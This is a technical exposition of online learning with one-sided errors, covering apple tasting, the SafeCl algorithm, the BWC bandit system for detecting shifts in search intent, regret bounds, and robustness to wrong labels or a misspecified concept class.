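When every label arrives, only the first and last rates occur. The middle rate arises because the learner has to search for its own misses. If up to k of infinitely many states can be faulty, the effective width is k + 1, and the number of mistakes grows with √(kT).

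### Width one and the diameter

A tree of width 1 is a single chain of inputs. Each path through it gives negative answers and then one positive answer, or negative answers all the way down. The chain x₁, …, x_d therefore meets the definition if

- for every t, some concept labels x_t positive and all the earlier inputs negative, and
- some concept labels all d inputs negative.

The first condition defines the diameter. The second determines whether SafeCl's worst case is d_F or d_F − 1. AL₁ therefore equals SafeCl's FP-complexity, and the effective width is 1 exactly when the diameter is finite.

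(Raman and colleagues describe a width-one tree as having only left branches, which stand for negative answers. Taken literally, this would drop the first condition, and repeating one input would give a chain of any length. But they also state that every finite class has effective width 1, and their proofs use the positive branches as well.)

Therefore, *a constant bound on mistakes is possible in apple tasting exactly when the diameter is finite*. SafeCl achieves such a bound in the finite case, and no learner can when the diameter is infinite, even one that uses randomness and accepts misses.

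The argument for the infinite case is a simple version of Raman and colleagues' lower-bound argument. The adversary takes a chain of m inputs that meets both conditions and presents each input m times in a row. Before each block of m rounds, it computes the probability that the learner will raise the alarm at least once during the block.

1. If the probability is at least 1/2, the adversary makes the input negative. The learner makes at least half a mistake on average, and the next block begins.
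2. If the probability is below 1/2, the adversary makes the input positive. More often than not the learner misses all m copies, so it makes more than m/2 mistakes on average, and the adversary can stop there.

If the second case never occurs, the learner makes at least m/2 mistakes over the m blocks. Either way, the learner makes at least m/2 mistakes on average within m² rounds. When the diameter is infinite, the adversary can choose m close to √T, so the number of mistakes grows at least as fast as √T/2.

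The argument is also informative when the diameter is finite. Let m be SafeCl's FP-complexity, and suppose the game lasts at least m² rounds. Then every learner can be made to err at least m/2 times on average, while SafeCl errs at most m times. *Over long runs of apple tasting, ruling out every miss at most doubles the worst-case number of mistakes.*

Receiving labels only after positive predictions changes the earlier comparison on 1,000 readings, where halving's nine misses cost 4,500 and SafeCl's 1,000 false alarms cost 10,000. Halving needed a label after each miss. Without those labels, an adversary can use blocks of only 20 rounds, because 20 misses cost as much as 1,000 false alarms. It can then force an expected cost of at least 5,000 on any learner within 20,000 rounds. SafeCl's cost never exceeds 10,000, which is twice that bound.

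### One faulty state among infinitely many

Never missing a faulty state leads to many more false alarms if exactly one of infinitely many states is faulty. Every new state could be the faulty one, so SafeCl raises the alarm at each of them, making a million false alarms if a million different healthy states appear.

A learner that accepts misses makes far fewer mistakes in total. When every label arrives, it can predict negative until it has seen the fault, so it makes one miss and no false alarms. Its converted version raises a random alarm about once in 1,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, it makes at most about 1,000 false alarms and 1,000 misses on average, or 2√T mistakes in total. By the block argument, no learner can guarantee an average below 500 mistakes.

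The frequency of the random alarms can also reflect what the errors cost. At the truck prices, one random alarm in about 141 rounds is best. The result is roughly 7,070 false alarms and 140 misses, which cost about 141,000 in total, compared with 10 million in SafeCl's worst case. Raising the alarm in every round is best only if a miss costs a million times as much as a false alarm.

But these totals are a poor guide when a fault is rare. If the faulty state appears only once, the learner with one random alarm in 141 rounds almost certainly misses it, while SafeCl catches it. That miss barely changes the total, but the √T rate is no use to an operator who cannot tolerate even one miss.

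The two learners also have different worst cases. SafeCl does worst when no state repeats, but a learner that never raises the alarm makes at most one mistake on such a sequence. The lower bound for learners that accept misses relies on repetition, because an undiscovered fault causes another miss each time its state recurs. If 1,000 states appear 1,000 times each, SafeCl makes at most 1,000 false alarms and no misses.

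### Learners without random alarms

A deterministic learner can also handle this example, without random alarms. It waits to raise the alarm on a state until it has stayed silent on that state r times, so it misses the fault at most r times. Each false alarm uses up r silent rounds, so there are at most T/r of them. With r = √T, the learner makes at most 2√T mistakes in total. Raman and colleagues extend the method to every class of Littlestone dimension 1, with a bound of 1 + 2√T.

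Over a million rounds, this learner raises no alarm the first 1,000 times the fault appears. A learner that raises alarms at random has the same bound on average, but it has some chance of catching the fault early.

Raman and colleagues conjectured that deterministic learners can learn every class that randomized learners can. Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved this in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*. For a class of Littlestone dimension L, their learner makes at most a constant times √(L·T·log T) mistakes, and for some classes no deterministic learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A randomized learner can guarantee at most 3√(LT) mistakes, so giving up randomness can increase the number of mistakes by a factor of about √(log T). When the diameter is finite, SafeCl achieves a constant bound without randomness.

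### When the learner chooses the order

Devale and colleagues consider apple tasting with a list of n inputs that the learner can examine in any order, as an inspector or an employer can when deciding which case to look at next. They find four rates instead of three. The table uses the star number, which measures how many inputs can each be the only positive one, and the self-directed dimension. The self-directed dimension is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes if it chooses the order and sees every label.

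| Properties of the class | Best number of mistakes on n inputs |
|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | proportional to n |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite star number | about √n, up to logarithmic factors |
| Finite star number, infinite self-directed dimension | unbounded, but at most proportional to log n |
| Finite star number and self-directed dimension | constant |

For a threshold between 0 and 1, an adversary who chooses the order can force a number of mistakes proportional to T, while a learner who starts at the highest reading and works downwards makes at most one mistake. For one faulty state among infinitely many, choosing the order does not help the learner much, because the healthy states don't indicate which one is faulty. With 1,000 states listed 1,000 times each, an adversary can force at least 666 mistakes on average.

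In the √n case, the learner has to accept misses. Devale and colleagues' Prune-and-Eat algorithm discards every concept that labels only a few of the remaining inputs positive. If one of the discarded concepts is true, predicting negative on all remaining inputs causes only those few misses. A substantial share of the concepts that are left must agree in labeling some input positive, so the learner predicts positive on that input to see its label. If the prediction is a false alarm, it rules out all the concepts that labeled the input positive.

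A learner that never misses a positive cannot discard concepts in this way. If the star number is infinite, then for any n an adversary can list n healthy inputs, any one of which could have been the only positive. The learner must test them all, so it raises n false alarms regardless of their order.

But if the star number s is finite, the learner does not need to risk any misses. Union-and-Eat, the algorithm described earlier, always tests the input that is positive in the most remaining labellings. It makes at most (s/c) ln n false positives, where c is at least 0.38, which gives the log n rate in the table. It counts labellings from the union closure because the original class may have no input that is positive in a fixed share of its labellings.

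For classes whose self-directed dimension is also finite, a second algorithm, Simulate-and-Eat, removes the dependence on n. It simulates a learner that receives every label and initially treats all of that learner's predictions as correct. The algorithm can check a positive prediction by testing the input. The difficulty is finding the first wrong negative prediction without testing every input predicted negative.

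To do this, the algorithm lists the inputs that the simulated learner called negative, in order. For each concept still possible, it finds the first input on the list that the concept labels positive. It tests the latest of these inputs, updates the possible concepts and repeats, moving towards the start of the list. If a test is a false alarm, the concept that led to the test labels the tested input positive and everything earlier on the list negative. It also labels the inputs of all previous false alarms negative, since otherwise their labels would have eliminated it. So for each false alarm, some concept labels its input positive and the inputs of all the other false alarms negative, which means there can be at most s false alarms.

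The search ends when the simulated learner makes its first mistake, and the simulation restarts from there with the corrected label. If the self-directed dimension is D, this happens at most D times, so there are at most s·D false alarms in total. For thresholds, s and D are both 1, which gives the same single false alarm as the learner that works downwards.

Union-and-Eat is hard to run on a long list because it has to count labellings. For a machine that is healthy when its ten features lie inside an unknown box, s is 20, so the bound for a million inputs is about 720 false alarms. But the only general limit on the number of labellings is about n²⁰, which is 10¹²⁰ for a million inputs.

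Shuffling the list and running SafeCl is far easier. The counting argument for boxes in random order applies to any fixed list, so the expected number of false alarms is at most about 236. This bound requires the true box to be fixed before the shuffle, whereas Union-and-Eat's guarantee holds in every run, even if an adversary chooses the labels as the learner goes along.

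## The original use: detecting when searchers want something new

Syed and colleagues designed SafeCl for a search engine in which, as in apple tasting, labels arrive only after positive predictions. What people want from a query can change abruptly. Most people who search for "independence day" want the US holiday, but when a film of that name came out, many wanted the film. Queries about news, seasonal topics and pop culture are prone to such shifts, and the paper cites research suggesting that they make up about half of all searches.

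Their system is BWC, short for "Bandit with Classifier". A bandit algorithm learns which search result people click most. A classifier uses signals about the query to predict when a different result has become the most clicked, and each positive prediction restarts the bandit algorithm.

The same three researchers and two colleagues patented a broader version for Microsoft. *Search queries with shifting intent* (Halverson, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2012) lists possible signals, including how often people enter, abandon or rephrase the query and how often news articles mention it.

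### The bandit algorithm

In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. The algorithm has to try each option often enough to find the best one without wasting too many rounds on the others.

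In BWC, the options are n search results for one query. In each round, someone enters the query, the system shows one result, and the person clicks on it or does not. The system's regret is the expected number of clicks it loses compared with showing the best result in every round.

UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, shows the result with the highest value of

(average click rate so far) + √(8 ln t / m),

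where t is the number of the round and m is how often the algorithm has shown that result. The second term is large for results it has rarely tried, so it keeps giving them a chance. If the click probabilities never change, the regret over T rounds is at most of order (n/Δ) log T, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best result's click probability and that of a worse result.

### Why a miss costs more than a restart

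Suppose a query has two results, with click probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Over a million rounds, UCB1 shows the worse result about 2,500 times and loses roughly 500 clicks.

Then people's interests change, and the first result's click probability drops to 0.1. Its average click rate still includes a million rounds from before the change, so it would take about another million to fall to 0.3. UCB1 starts to favour the other result somewhat earlier, but by then it has lost well over 100,000 clicks. Restarting when the change happened would have limited the loss to about 500 clicks over the next million rounds. An unnecessary restart loses about as many, so it is worth accepting many false alarms to avoid missing one change.

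UCB1 can also be slow to detect when a result improves. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that an algorithm of this kind rarely tries the options it has estimated to be worse, so it gets little evidence that one of them has become the best. Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that any algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes can have regret of order T/log T or more when something does.

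### How the system makes its own labels

The classifier needs feedback on which of its positive predictions were wrong. BWC infers this from clicks. Human labelling would be difficult, because few people could say whether any event on a particular day affected searches for "tomato".

It alternates between two kinds of phase and starts a fresh copy of the bandit algorithm in each:

- In an *adapting phase*, the classifier makes a prediction in every round, and the phase ends as soon as it predicts positive.
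- A *testing phase* follows and lasts L rounds, during which BWC does not use the classifier.

In any phase that lasts at least L rounds, the bandit algorithm produces two lists after round L, one of the results that seem best and one of those that seem clearly worse. At the end of a testing phase, BWC compares the "clearly worse" list with the "best" list from the most recent earlier phase of at least L rounds.

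If the lists have no result in common, no former favourite has lost its place. BWC concludes that the positive prediction was a false alarm and gives the classifier a negative label for that input. If a result appears on both lists, BWC gives no label. When the film comes out, for example, the holiday page moves from "best" to "clearly worse", so the classifier receives no label. (Syed and colleagues printed this condition the wrong way round in the 2009 conference version and corrected it in 2010.)

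BWC does not check negative predictions this way because each check requires the system to explore again, which would waste clicks whenever it was already showing the best result.

To produce the lists, the paper modifies UCB1 by making its exploration term six times as large. Showing random results for L rounds would be a simple alternative, but it would lose clicks in proportion to L. The modified algorithm estimates how much worse a result is than the best by subtracting that result's average click rate from that of the result it has shown most often in the second half of the rounds so far.

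Let ε_S be the smallest drop that the system must detect. A result goes on the "best" list if its estimated gap is at most ε_S/4, and on the "clearly worse" list if its estimated gap is more than ε_S/2. With high probability, the error in each estimate is less than the sum of two terms, a quarter of the true gap and a term that shrinks over time. If L is of order (n/ε_S²) log T, the second term is at most ε_S/4. A best result has a true gap of zero, so its estimated gap is at most ε_S/4. A result that is worse by at least ε_S has an estimated gap of more than ε_S/2. Both therefore go on the correct list.

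With the larger exploration term, each restart loses more clicks. In the example with two results, the loss rises from about 500 clicks to about 12,000, which is still far less than the loss from a miss.

### Avoiding a circular proof

The labels are reliable only if no unnoticed change disturbs the comparison. That requires a classifier that catches every change, but SafeCl is guaranteed to do so only if its labels are correct. Syed and colleagues avoid this circularity by considering the first time anything could go wrong.

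The proof first covers the case where the bandit algorithm's lists are wrong. The probability of this happening at any point in the run is of order 1/T, and it can lose at most T clicks, so it adds only a constant to the expected regret. The rest of the proof assumes that the lists are correct and that changes are at least 2L rounds apart.

1. *A wrong label requires a change in the adapting phase just before the test.* A wrong label is a negative label on an input that did mark a change. The comparison would have detected one change, so there must have been another since the start of the earlier phase used in the comparison. That other change happened at least 2L rounds before the test. If BWC had skipped the last adapting phase for being shorter than L, the comparison would reach back less than 2L rounds. The comparison must therefore have used that adapting phase, and the other change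 happened during it.
2. *A change during an adapting phase requires an earlier wrong label.* A positive prediction would have ended the phase, so the classifier must have missed the change. A safe classifier can do that only after receiving a wrong label.

Suppose some adapting phase contains a change, and consider the first one that does. Step 2 implies that the classifier had already received a wrong label, so by step 1 an earlier adapting phase contained a change. This contradicts the choice of the first such phase. So no adapting phase contains a change, and every label is correct.

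A change can still happen during a testing phase, when BWC is not using the classifier. The bandit algorithm may then show the wrong result for up to L rounds, until the next phase starts a fresh copy. Such a change can also prevent BWC from labelling a false alarm, so the same input may cause another false alarm later. With k changes, at most 2k testing phases end without a label.

### What the system assumes

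The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Some concept in F determines from the query's signals whether a change occurs in the current round.
- At every change, a result that was previously the best becomes worse than the new best by more than ε_S.
- Changes are at least 2L rounds apart.

The first is the realizability assumption, which is demanding here because the signals have to identify the exact round of the change. If a news story causes a jump in searches that lasts for days, the next search has almost the same signals as the one that marked the change, but its correct label is negative. Raw search volume would therefore be a poor signal, and a measure of how suddenly it has risen would be better.

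The signals do not need to indicate which result is now best. Syed and colleagues point out that this makes their assumption weaker than the usual one in "contextual bandit" problems, where the signals do carry that information.

### The regret bound

Let D be the classifier's FP-complexity, which for SafeCl is at most d_F, and let R₀(t) be a concave bound on the bandit algorithm's regret over t rounds without a change. BWC's regret is then at most

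(2k + D) · R₀(T/(2k + D)) + (k + D) · R₀(L) + kL.

The first term covers the adapting phases, of which there are at most 2k + D. The second covers testing phases without a change, and the third covers those in which a change leaves the bandit algorithm with outdated information. For SafeCl and the modified UCB1, the total is at most of order

((3k + 2d_F) · n/Δ + k · n/ε_S²) · log T.

Suppose a query has five results and ten changes, Δ and ε_S are both 0.2, and the classifier uses boxes with ten features and a margin of 0.1, so that d_F is 201. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on lost clicks is 12,050 ln T, where T is the number of searches for the query, and 83% of it comes from false alarms. The bound is uninformative for queries with fewer than about 143,000 searches, because it exceeds T. For a billion searches, it is about 250,000 lost clicks, or 0.025% of the searches.

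### What no algorithm can avoid

Without the signals, logarithmic regret is impossible even if there is only one change. Suppose one result always has a click probability of 1/2. The other starts at 1/2 − ε and may later rise to 1/2 + ε. Clicks on the first result provide no information about the second, so the algorithm has to show the second to detect the rise.

The proof is the block argument from apple tasting, with √T blocks of √T rounds each. Showing the second result takes the place of raising the alarm. Either the algorithm tests the second result so often that it loses at least ε√T/2 clicks when nothing changes, or the adversary places the rise in a block where the algorithm probably never tests the second result, and the algorithm loses at least as many clicks.

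This limit still applies to newer methods that detect changes from clicks alone. Huang and colleagues' algorithm tries every option at regular intervals and restarts when any option seems to have changed. If changes are far enough apart, its regret is at most order √(nkT log T), and they prove that no method can guarantee less than order √(nkT).

Extra structure can improve the bounds. For example, *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) notes that logarithmic regret is possible if all options change at once. In that case, the algorithm can notice a change without trying the options it has stopped using.

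An algorithm that does use the signals still cannot avoid the cost of a large diameter. Syed and colleagues prove that any algorithm can be forced to have a regret of order T^(1/3) or of order d_F log T, even with two results and a single change. (The conference version gives the larger of T^(1/3) and d_F, multiplied by log T. This cannot be right, because for small diameters it would exceed BWC's upper bound.)

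The proof again uses one result with a click probability of 1/2. The other starts at about 0.42 and may rise to 0.58. When d_F is below T^(1/3), the adversary divides the rounds into d_F phases of at least T^(2/3) rounds each. Each phase begins with the next input from a longest sequence in the definition of the diameter, so the signals leave open the possibility of a change there. Every other input is one that all concepts label negative. There are two cases:

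1. *The algorithm usually tests the second result at least log T times in every phase.* If nothing has changed, it loses clicks in proportion to log T per phase, or d_F log T in total.
2. *In some phase it usually tests the second result less often.* The adversary makes the rise happen there. With so few tests, the algorithm still fails to notice with probability at least T^(−1/3)/2. Failing to notice costs a number of clicks proportional to T^(2/3), so the expected loss is of order T^(1/3).

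If d_F is at least T^(1/3), a similar argument with T^(1/3) phases gives a bound of order T^(1/3).

It may therefore be better to ignore the signals when the class has a large diameter. If we compare only √T with d_F ln T, using the signals for a query searched one million times is worthwhile if the diameter is below about 72. For half-spaces with ten features and a margin of 0.1, the diameter is at least 643, so the query would need at least 146 million searches for the signals to be worth using.

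### The experiments

Syed and colleagues had no access to live search traffic, so they tested BWC on synthetic data. They simulated 100 queries with five results each and three million impressions in total, where an impression is one user entering a query and seeing a result. Each shifting query changed at most ten times, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

They compared BWC with three other methods. ORA restarts UCB1 at exactly the right times, which it is given in advance. Plain UCB1 never restarts. EXP3.S is a randomized algorithm designed for click probabilities that can change at any time. The first table gives the total regret, in thousands of clicks, as the share of shifting queries varies.

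| Share of shifting queries | ORA | BWC | UCB1 | EXP3.S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 78.4 |
| 1/8 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 34.1 | 123.7 |
| 1/4 | 30.4 | 39.9 | 114.9 | 180.2 |
| 3/8 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 84.2 | 197.6 |
| 1/2 | 39.5 | 99.4 | 140.0 | 243.1 |

BWC loses clicks early on because its classifier raises many false alarms before it has received enough negative labels. Plain UCB1 does best during this period. But even with no shifting queries, BWC lost only about 600 more clicks than UCB1 in total, or 3.5%.

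Whenever some queries shifted, BWC did better than UCB1 and EXP3.S. Syed and colleagues write that its advantage grows with the share of shifting queries, but the figures only partly support this. UCB1's regret was 2.9 times BWC's when a quarter of the queries shifted, but only 1.4 times when half did. With half the queries shifting, BWC lost 2.5 times as many clicks as ORA.

The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10,000 clicks for BWC and 12,000 for UCB1 when three-eighths of the queries shifted. Syed and colleagues use this variation to explain why UCB1's regret fell when the share of shifting queries rose from one quarter to three-eighths. They suggest that the runs at three-eighths may have had fewer or smaller changes. But the drop was about 31,000 clicks, and an average of ten independent runs with a standard deviation of 12,000 should be accurate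 to within about 4,000. Chance is a good explanation only if the runs at one quarter varied much more, or if the runs at each setting were not independent.

The second table gives the regret, again in thousands, for different numbers of features.

| Features | ORA | BWC | UCB1 | EXP3.S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.9 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 111.6 |
| 20 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 33.5 | 109.4 |
| 30 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 31.1 | 112.5 |
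| 40 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 37.4 | 121.3 |

The diameter for boxes grows in proportion to the number of features, so the bound allows BWC's regret to grow too. In the simulations it did not, which surprised Syed and colleagues. The bound describes the worst case, and the simulated inputs were probably much easier. If they were random, most false alarms would have come early, when a restart discards little information.

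The paper also describes its experiments inconsistently. It says that a change occurs when the signals lie outside a box with one corner at the origin. With two signals, such as search volume and the rate at which people abandon the query, this means that at least one exceeds its threshold, but the paper says that both must.

SafeCl for boxes is not safe under the second rule. High volume with low abandonment would be negative, and so would low volume with high abandonment. The smallest box around those two inputs can include an input where both are high, so SafeCl would miss a real change. The paper does not make clear which rule the simulation used.

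The simulation also could not test whether real query signals identify changes reliably, because it generated the changes from a rule that fits the assumption. Syed and colleagues leave a realistic test to future work. They suggest replaying old search logs, but warn that these may contain too little data on results the search engine rarely showed.

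## When a label is wrong or the true concept lies outside the class

SafeCl's guarantee assumes that every negative label is correct and that the true concept belongs to F. If either assumption fails, SafeCl can miss the same fault any number of times.

### One wrong negative label

In the earlier run with two gauges, the machine is fine from 60 to 70 degrees and 3 to 6 bar. After six rounds the safe set covers 62–68 degrees and 4–6 bar. Suppose the machine then fails at 80 degrees. SafeCl raises the alarm, but the machine has cooled by the time the mechanic arrives, so the mechanic reports that nothing is wrong.

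| Round | Input | Prediction | True label | Label received | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80°, 5 bar | +1 | +1 | −1 (wrong) | 62–80°, 4–6 bar |
| 8 | 75°, 5 bar | −1, miss | +1 | none | 62–80°, 4–6 bar |
| 9 | 60°, 3 bar | +1 | −1 | −1 | 60–80°, 3–6 bar |
| 10 | 78°, 3 bar | −1, miss | +1 | none | 60–80°, 3–6 bar |

The wrong label puts 30 faulty combinations into the safe set. The correct label in round 9 raises that number to 40 by stretching the box down to 3 bar across the whole false temperature range. Without it, SafeCl would have caught the fault in round 10.

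SafeCl cannot undo the effect of a wrong negative label, because the safe set never shrinks. It also cannot detect the error from negative labels alone, because any finite set of readings fits inside some box, so those labels are always consistent with the class. A positive label inside the smallest box containing the negative readings would expose the error, but SafeCl ignores positive labels. Syed and colleagues warn that wrong labels may contaminate a classifier "perhaps even permanently", and for SafeCl on boxes the contamination is always permanent.

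A careful mechanic only delays the problem. If the mechanic has an independent 1% chance of missing each real fault, the chance of at least one wrong label exceeds 50% after 69 real faults.

The damage from a wrong label depends on how much SafeCl can infer from a single label under the class. On the machine with n warning lights, one wrong label while three lights are on makes SafeCl ignore all three. If the class allows any set of states to be faulty, one wrong label affects only one state, but SafeCl then needs a separate label for every healthy state.

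The limit on negative labels still holds in both cases, because its proof uses only the fact that each new alarm lies outside the safe set of the earlier negatives. At most d_F alarms can ever lead to a negative label, whether or not that label is correct. The operator therefore sees alarms become rarer whether SafeCl is learning or failing.

### A true concept outside the class

The operator of the first machine believed that its threshold lay between 60 and 75 degrees. Suppose the threshold is really 78 degrees. At a reading of 76, SafeCl raises the alarm, and the mechanic correctly reports that the machine is fine. No threshold up to 75 fits that label, so SafeCl's search fails on every later input, and SafeCl predicts negative even at 100 degrees.

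SafeCl responds the same way when no concept fits the negatives as when the input is safe. A separate check could raise an alarm whenever no concept fits, but for boxes it would never raise one.

Suppose the machine with two gauges can run safely above 4 bar only up to 66 degrees. Within the old normal ranges, the eight combinations of 67–70 degrees with 5 or 6 bar are now faulty. The machine is fine at 60 degrees and 6 bar, and at 70 degrees and 3 bar. The smallest box around those two readings contains all eight faults, so after seeing just these two correct labels, SafeCl misses all eight from then on.

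SafeCl stays safe if the true positive region is a union of positive regions from F. On a finite set of inputs, with concepts that label every input, this condition is also necessary. Otherwise, the true positive region contains some input x that is labelled negative by every concept that labels all the true negatives negative. An adversary can present all the true negatives first, which puts x in the safe set, and then repeat x forever.

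### What a larger class costs

The operator can guard against this failure by choosing a larger class. For the first machine, allowing thresholds from 60 to 90 degrees instead of 60 to 75 raises the diameter from 16 to 31.

The class of boxes needs a bigger change. If the gauges show whole numbers from 60 to 79 degrees and from 1 to 10 bar, there are 200 combinations. The diameter for boxes is then 29, counting one initial reading, 19 steps of temperature and 9 steps of pressure. A larger class gives each pressure its own normal temperature range, which may be empty. This class contains the true concept for the machine that tolerates high pressure only when cool, so SafeCl is safe again.

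In this class, a healthy reading at one pressure gives no information about any other pressure. Each of the ten ranges can grow one degree at a time through all 20 temperatures, so the diameter is 200, the number of possible inputs. The increase is smaller when readings are random. The counting argument used earlier limits the average number of false alarms over 10,000 random readings to about 35 for boxes and 144 for the larger class.

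The larger class also confines a wrong label to one pressure, although SafeCl still cannot remove it.

The operator has to choose the size of the class with little help from the data. If labels arrive only after alarms, a class that is too small causes misses that nobody sees.

### A concept that changes

A change in the true concept is dangerous when it makes a healthy input faulty. Suppose wear lowers the machine's upper temperature limit from 70 to 66 degrees. SafeCl still relies on an earlier negative label at 68 degrees, which was correct when it arrived, so it misses faults at 67 and 68. If the limit rises to 74 instead, SafeCl only raises some extra false alarms.

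The search system also relies on a fixed concept. What people want from a query may change, but Syed and colleagues assume that the rule connecting the signals to those changes stays the same.

One simple remedy is to discard each negative label after W rounds. A wrong or outdated label can then cause misses for at most W rounds, but false alarms never stop. Within any W consecutive rounds, SafeCl still has the labels from all earlier false alarms in those rounds, so it raises at most d_F of them. For the box with diameter 29 and W = 1,000, the limit changes from 29 false alarms in total to 29 in any 1,000 consecutive readings. The guarantee against misses holds only while no stored label is wrong or outdated.

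### Discarding labels that contradict each other

Another approach is to let positive labels correct the safe set. Auer and Cesa-Bianchi (1994), in *On-Line Learning with Malicious Noise and the Closure Algorithm*, extend the closure algorithm to data in which an adversary has falsified K labels. For an intersection-closed class, their algorithm makes at most

m + (d + 1)K

mistakes, where m is the closure algorithm's mistake bound without noise and d measures the complexity of the class.

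A modified SafeCl shows how a bound of this form can arise when the class is union-closed with VC dimension d and a label arrives in every round.

1. *After a positive prediction and a negative label,* the rule adds the input to N, as SafeCl does.
2. *After a negative prediction and a positive label,* the rule finds at most d members of N that have the same safe set as all of N. These alone force the negative prediction, so at least one of their labels, or the new positive label, is wrong. The rule discards these members of N.

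Each contradiction requires at least one new wrong label, so there are at most K contradictions, and they discard at most dK negatives. The negatives that the rule never discards form a sequence of the kind that defines the diameter, so there are at most m of them, or m + 1 if one has a wrong label, in which case there are at most K − 1 contradictions. The three counts add up to at most m + dK + K.

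In the run above, a positive label after the miss in round 8 would trigger the second step. The readings that set the edges of the box are 62 degrees at 6 bar, 64 degrees at 4 bar and the false one at 80 degrees. The rule discards all three, which leaves only the reading at 68 degrees and 5 bar. Because two of the discarded labels were correct, the rule will repeat some false alarms. On the grid of 200 combinations, where m = 29 and d = 4, the rule makes at most 44 mistakes if three labels are wrong.

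This rule misses at most K positives, because each miss uses up a different wrong label. One wrong label can cause only one miss, whereas with SafeCl it could cause any number. But a wrong positive label, which SafeCl would ignore, can make the rule discard good negatives. The rule also depends on getting labels after negative predictions. Apple tasting doesn't provide these, so the operator would have to raise alarms at random to find the contradictions.

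If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, K keeps growing. In *On-Line Learning of Rectangles in Noisy Environments*, Auer (1993) studies a learner that proposes a box and receives a counterexample, where a certain fraction of the counterexamples are noisy. A learner that may propose only boxes can find the true box with n features if and only if that fraction is below 1/(n + 1). Auer also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for fractions below 1/(2n + 1). The discarding rule has the same limit as that algorithm, because a box has 2n sides and each wrong label can lead to 2n + 1 mistakes. With two gauges, the limits are one third and one fifth, and with ten features they are about 9% and 5%.

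Learners that study random examples face a limit of their own, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) derives from a theorem of Kearns and Li. An adversary may replace a share η of the examples with anything. Suppose two concepts disagree only on an input v, which makes up a share ε of the honest examples, and the adversary makes every replacement a copy of v with the wrong label. The learner then sees v with the correct label at rate (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at rate η. When η = ε/(1 + ε), these rates are equal and no learner can tell which concept is true. If a fault accounts for 1% of readings, corrupting just under 1% of the examples is enough to hide it.

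### Accepting a small rate of misses

A learner can also give up the assumption that any concept in F is correct. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (2009), let the examples come from any fixed distribution over inputs and labels, so the same input may be positive on one occasion and negative on another. With misses as the forbidden error, this is the negative reliable learning mentioned earlier, which requires that, with high probability,

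- the learner's rate of misses is at most ε, and
- its rate of false alarms is at most ε above that of the best concept in F that has no misses.

A class that is too small now causes false alarms instead of misses. The machine that tolerates high pressure only when cool has 36 healthy combinations. The best box that contains no fault, from 60 to 66 degrees and 3 to 6 bar, covers 28 of them. A learner that matches this box raises false alarms on the other eight, while SafeCl would eventually miss eight faults.

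Kalai and colleagues obtain such a learner from an ordinary one, which aims only to be nearly as accurate as the best concept in F. They state the method for false positives. In the mirrored version for misses, the learner changes each negative label to positive with probability 1/2 − ε/4 and trains the ordinary learner on the result. For ε = 0.1, this changes 47.5% of the negative labels. Where the machine is never faulty, most labels stay negative, so predicting negative is more accurate. Where it is faulty 5% of the time, 50.1% of the labels become positive, so predicting positive is more accurate. Because the difference is small, the ordinary learner has to come within ε²/2, or 0.005, of the best accuracy.

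Forbidding one kind of error can make computation easier. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* gives a simple polynomial-time algorithm for "or" rules with false positives forbidden. Swapping the labels gives an algorithm for conjunctions with false negatives forbidden.

This approach needs random examples with both positive and negative labels, and new inputs must come from the same distribution. With one reading a minute, a permitted rate of ε = 0.001 still allows about 500 misses a year, which may include every occurrence of a rare fault.

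### Testing the uncertain cases

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, by Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, also assumes random inputs, but its learner works online and receives a label only when it pays for a test. A patient with features x is ill with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·θ)), with unknown weights θ. For each patient, the learner either runs a test or predicts "ill" or "healthy" without one. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must keep the share of wrong predictions among all patients so far at or below α throughout the run.

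An oracle that knows θ and the distribution of patients would test everyone whose score x·θ lies between −τ and τ, and predict "healthy" below that range and "ill" above it. It would choose the smallest τ that keeps the expected error rate at α. The learner, SCOUT, estimates θ from the tests it makes in even-numbered rounds and the distribution from the patients in odd-numbered rounds. It then widens the testing range to allow for errors in both estimates. Over T patients, it makes about √T more tests than the oracle, ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. In simulations with α at 5% and 10%, SCOUT's error rate began far below α and approached it without exceeding it.

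SCOUT's guarantee limits only the overall error rate, which includes the patients it tests. The analysis assumes that x and θ both have length at most 1, so every score lies between −1 and 1. Every patient's chance of being ill is then between 27% and 73%, and each prediction without a test is wrong at least 27% of the time. The overall rate stays low only because the learner tests most patients and makes no errors on them. For α = 5%, even the oracle must test at least 81% of patients. A patient whom SCOUT declares healthy without a test may well be ill, whereas a negative prediction from SafeCl is certain to be correct if its assumptions hold.

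The limit α also applies to misses and false alarms combined. Baharav and colleagues suggest separate limits for each as a simple extension, and they leave the case where patients do not arrive at random to future work. Their May 2026 AISTATS slides list an application to malaria screening as work in progress.

### Extra correct labels

A biased selection of correct labels can also mislead some learners. Suppose a machine is faulty above 70 degrees, and a learner places the boundary halfway between the highest healthy reading and the lowest faulty one. With readings of 69 and 71, it correctly places the boundary at 70. If someone adds a correct negative (healthy) label at 70, the boundary moves to 70.5, and the learner misses faults between 70 and 70.5.

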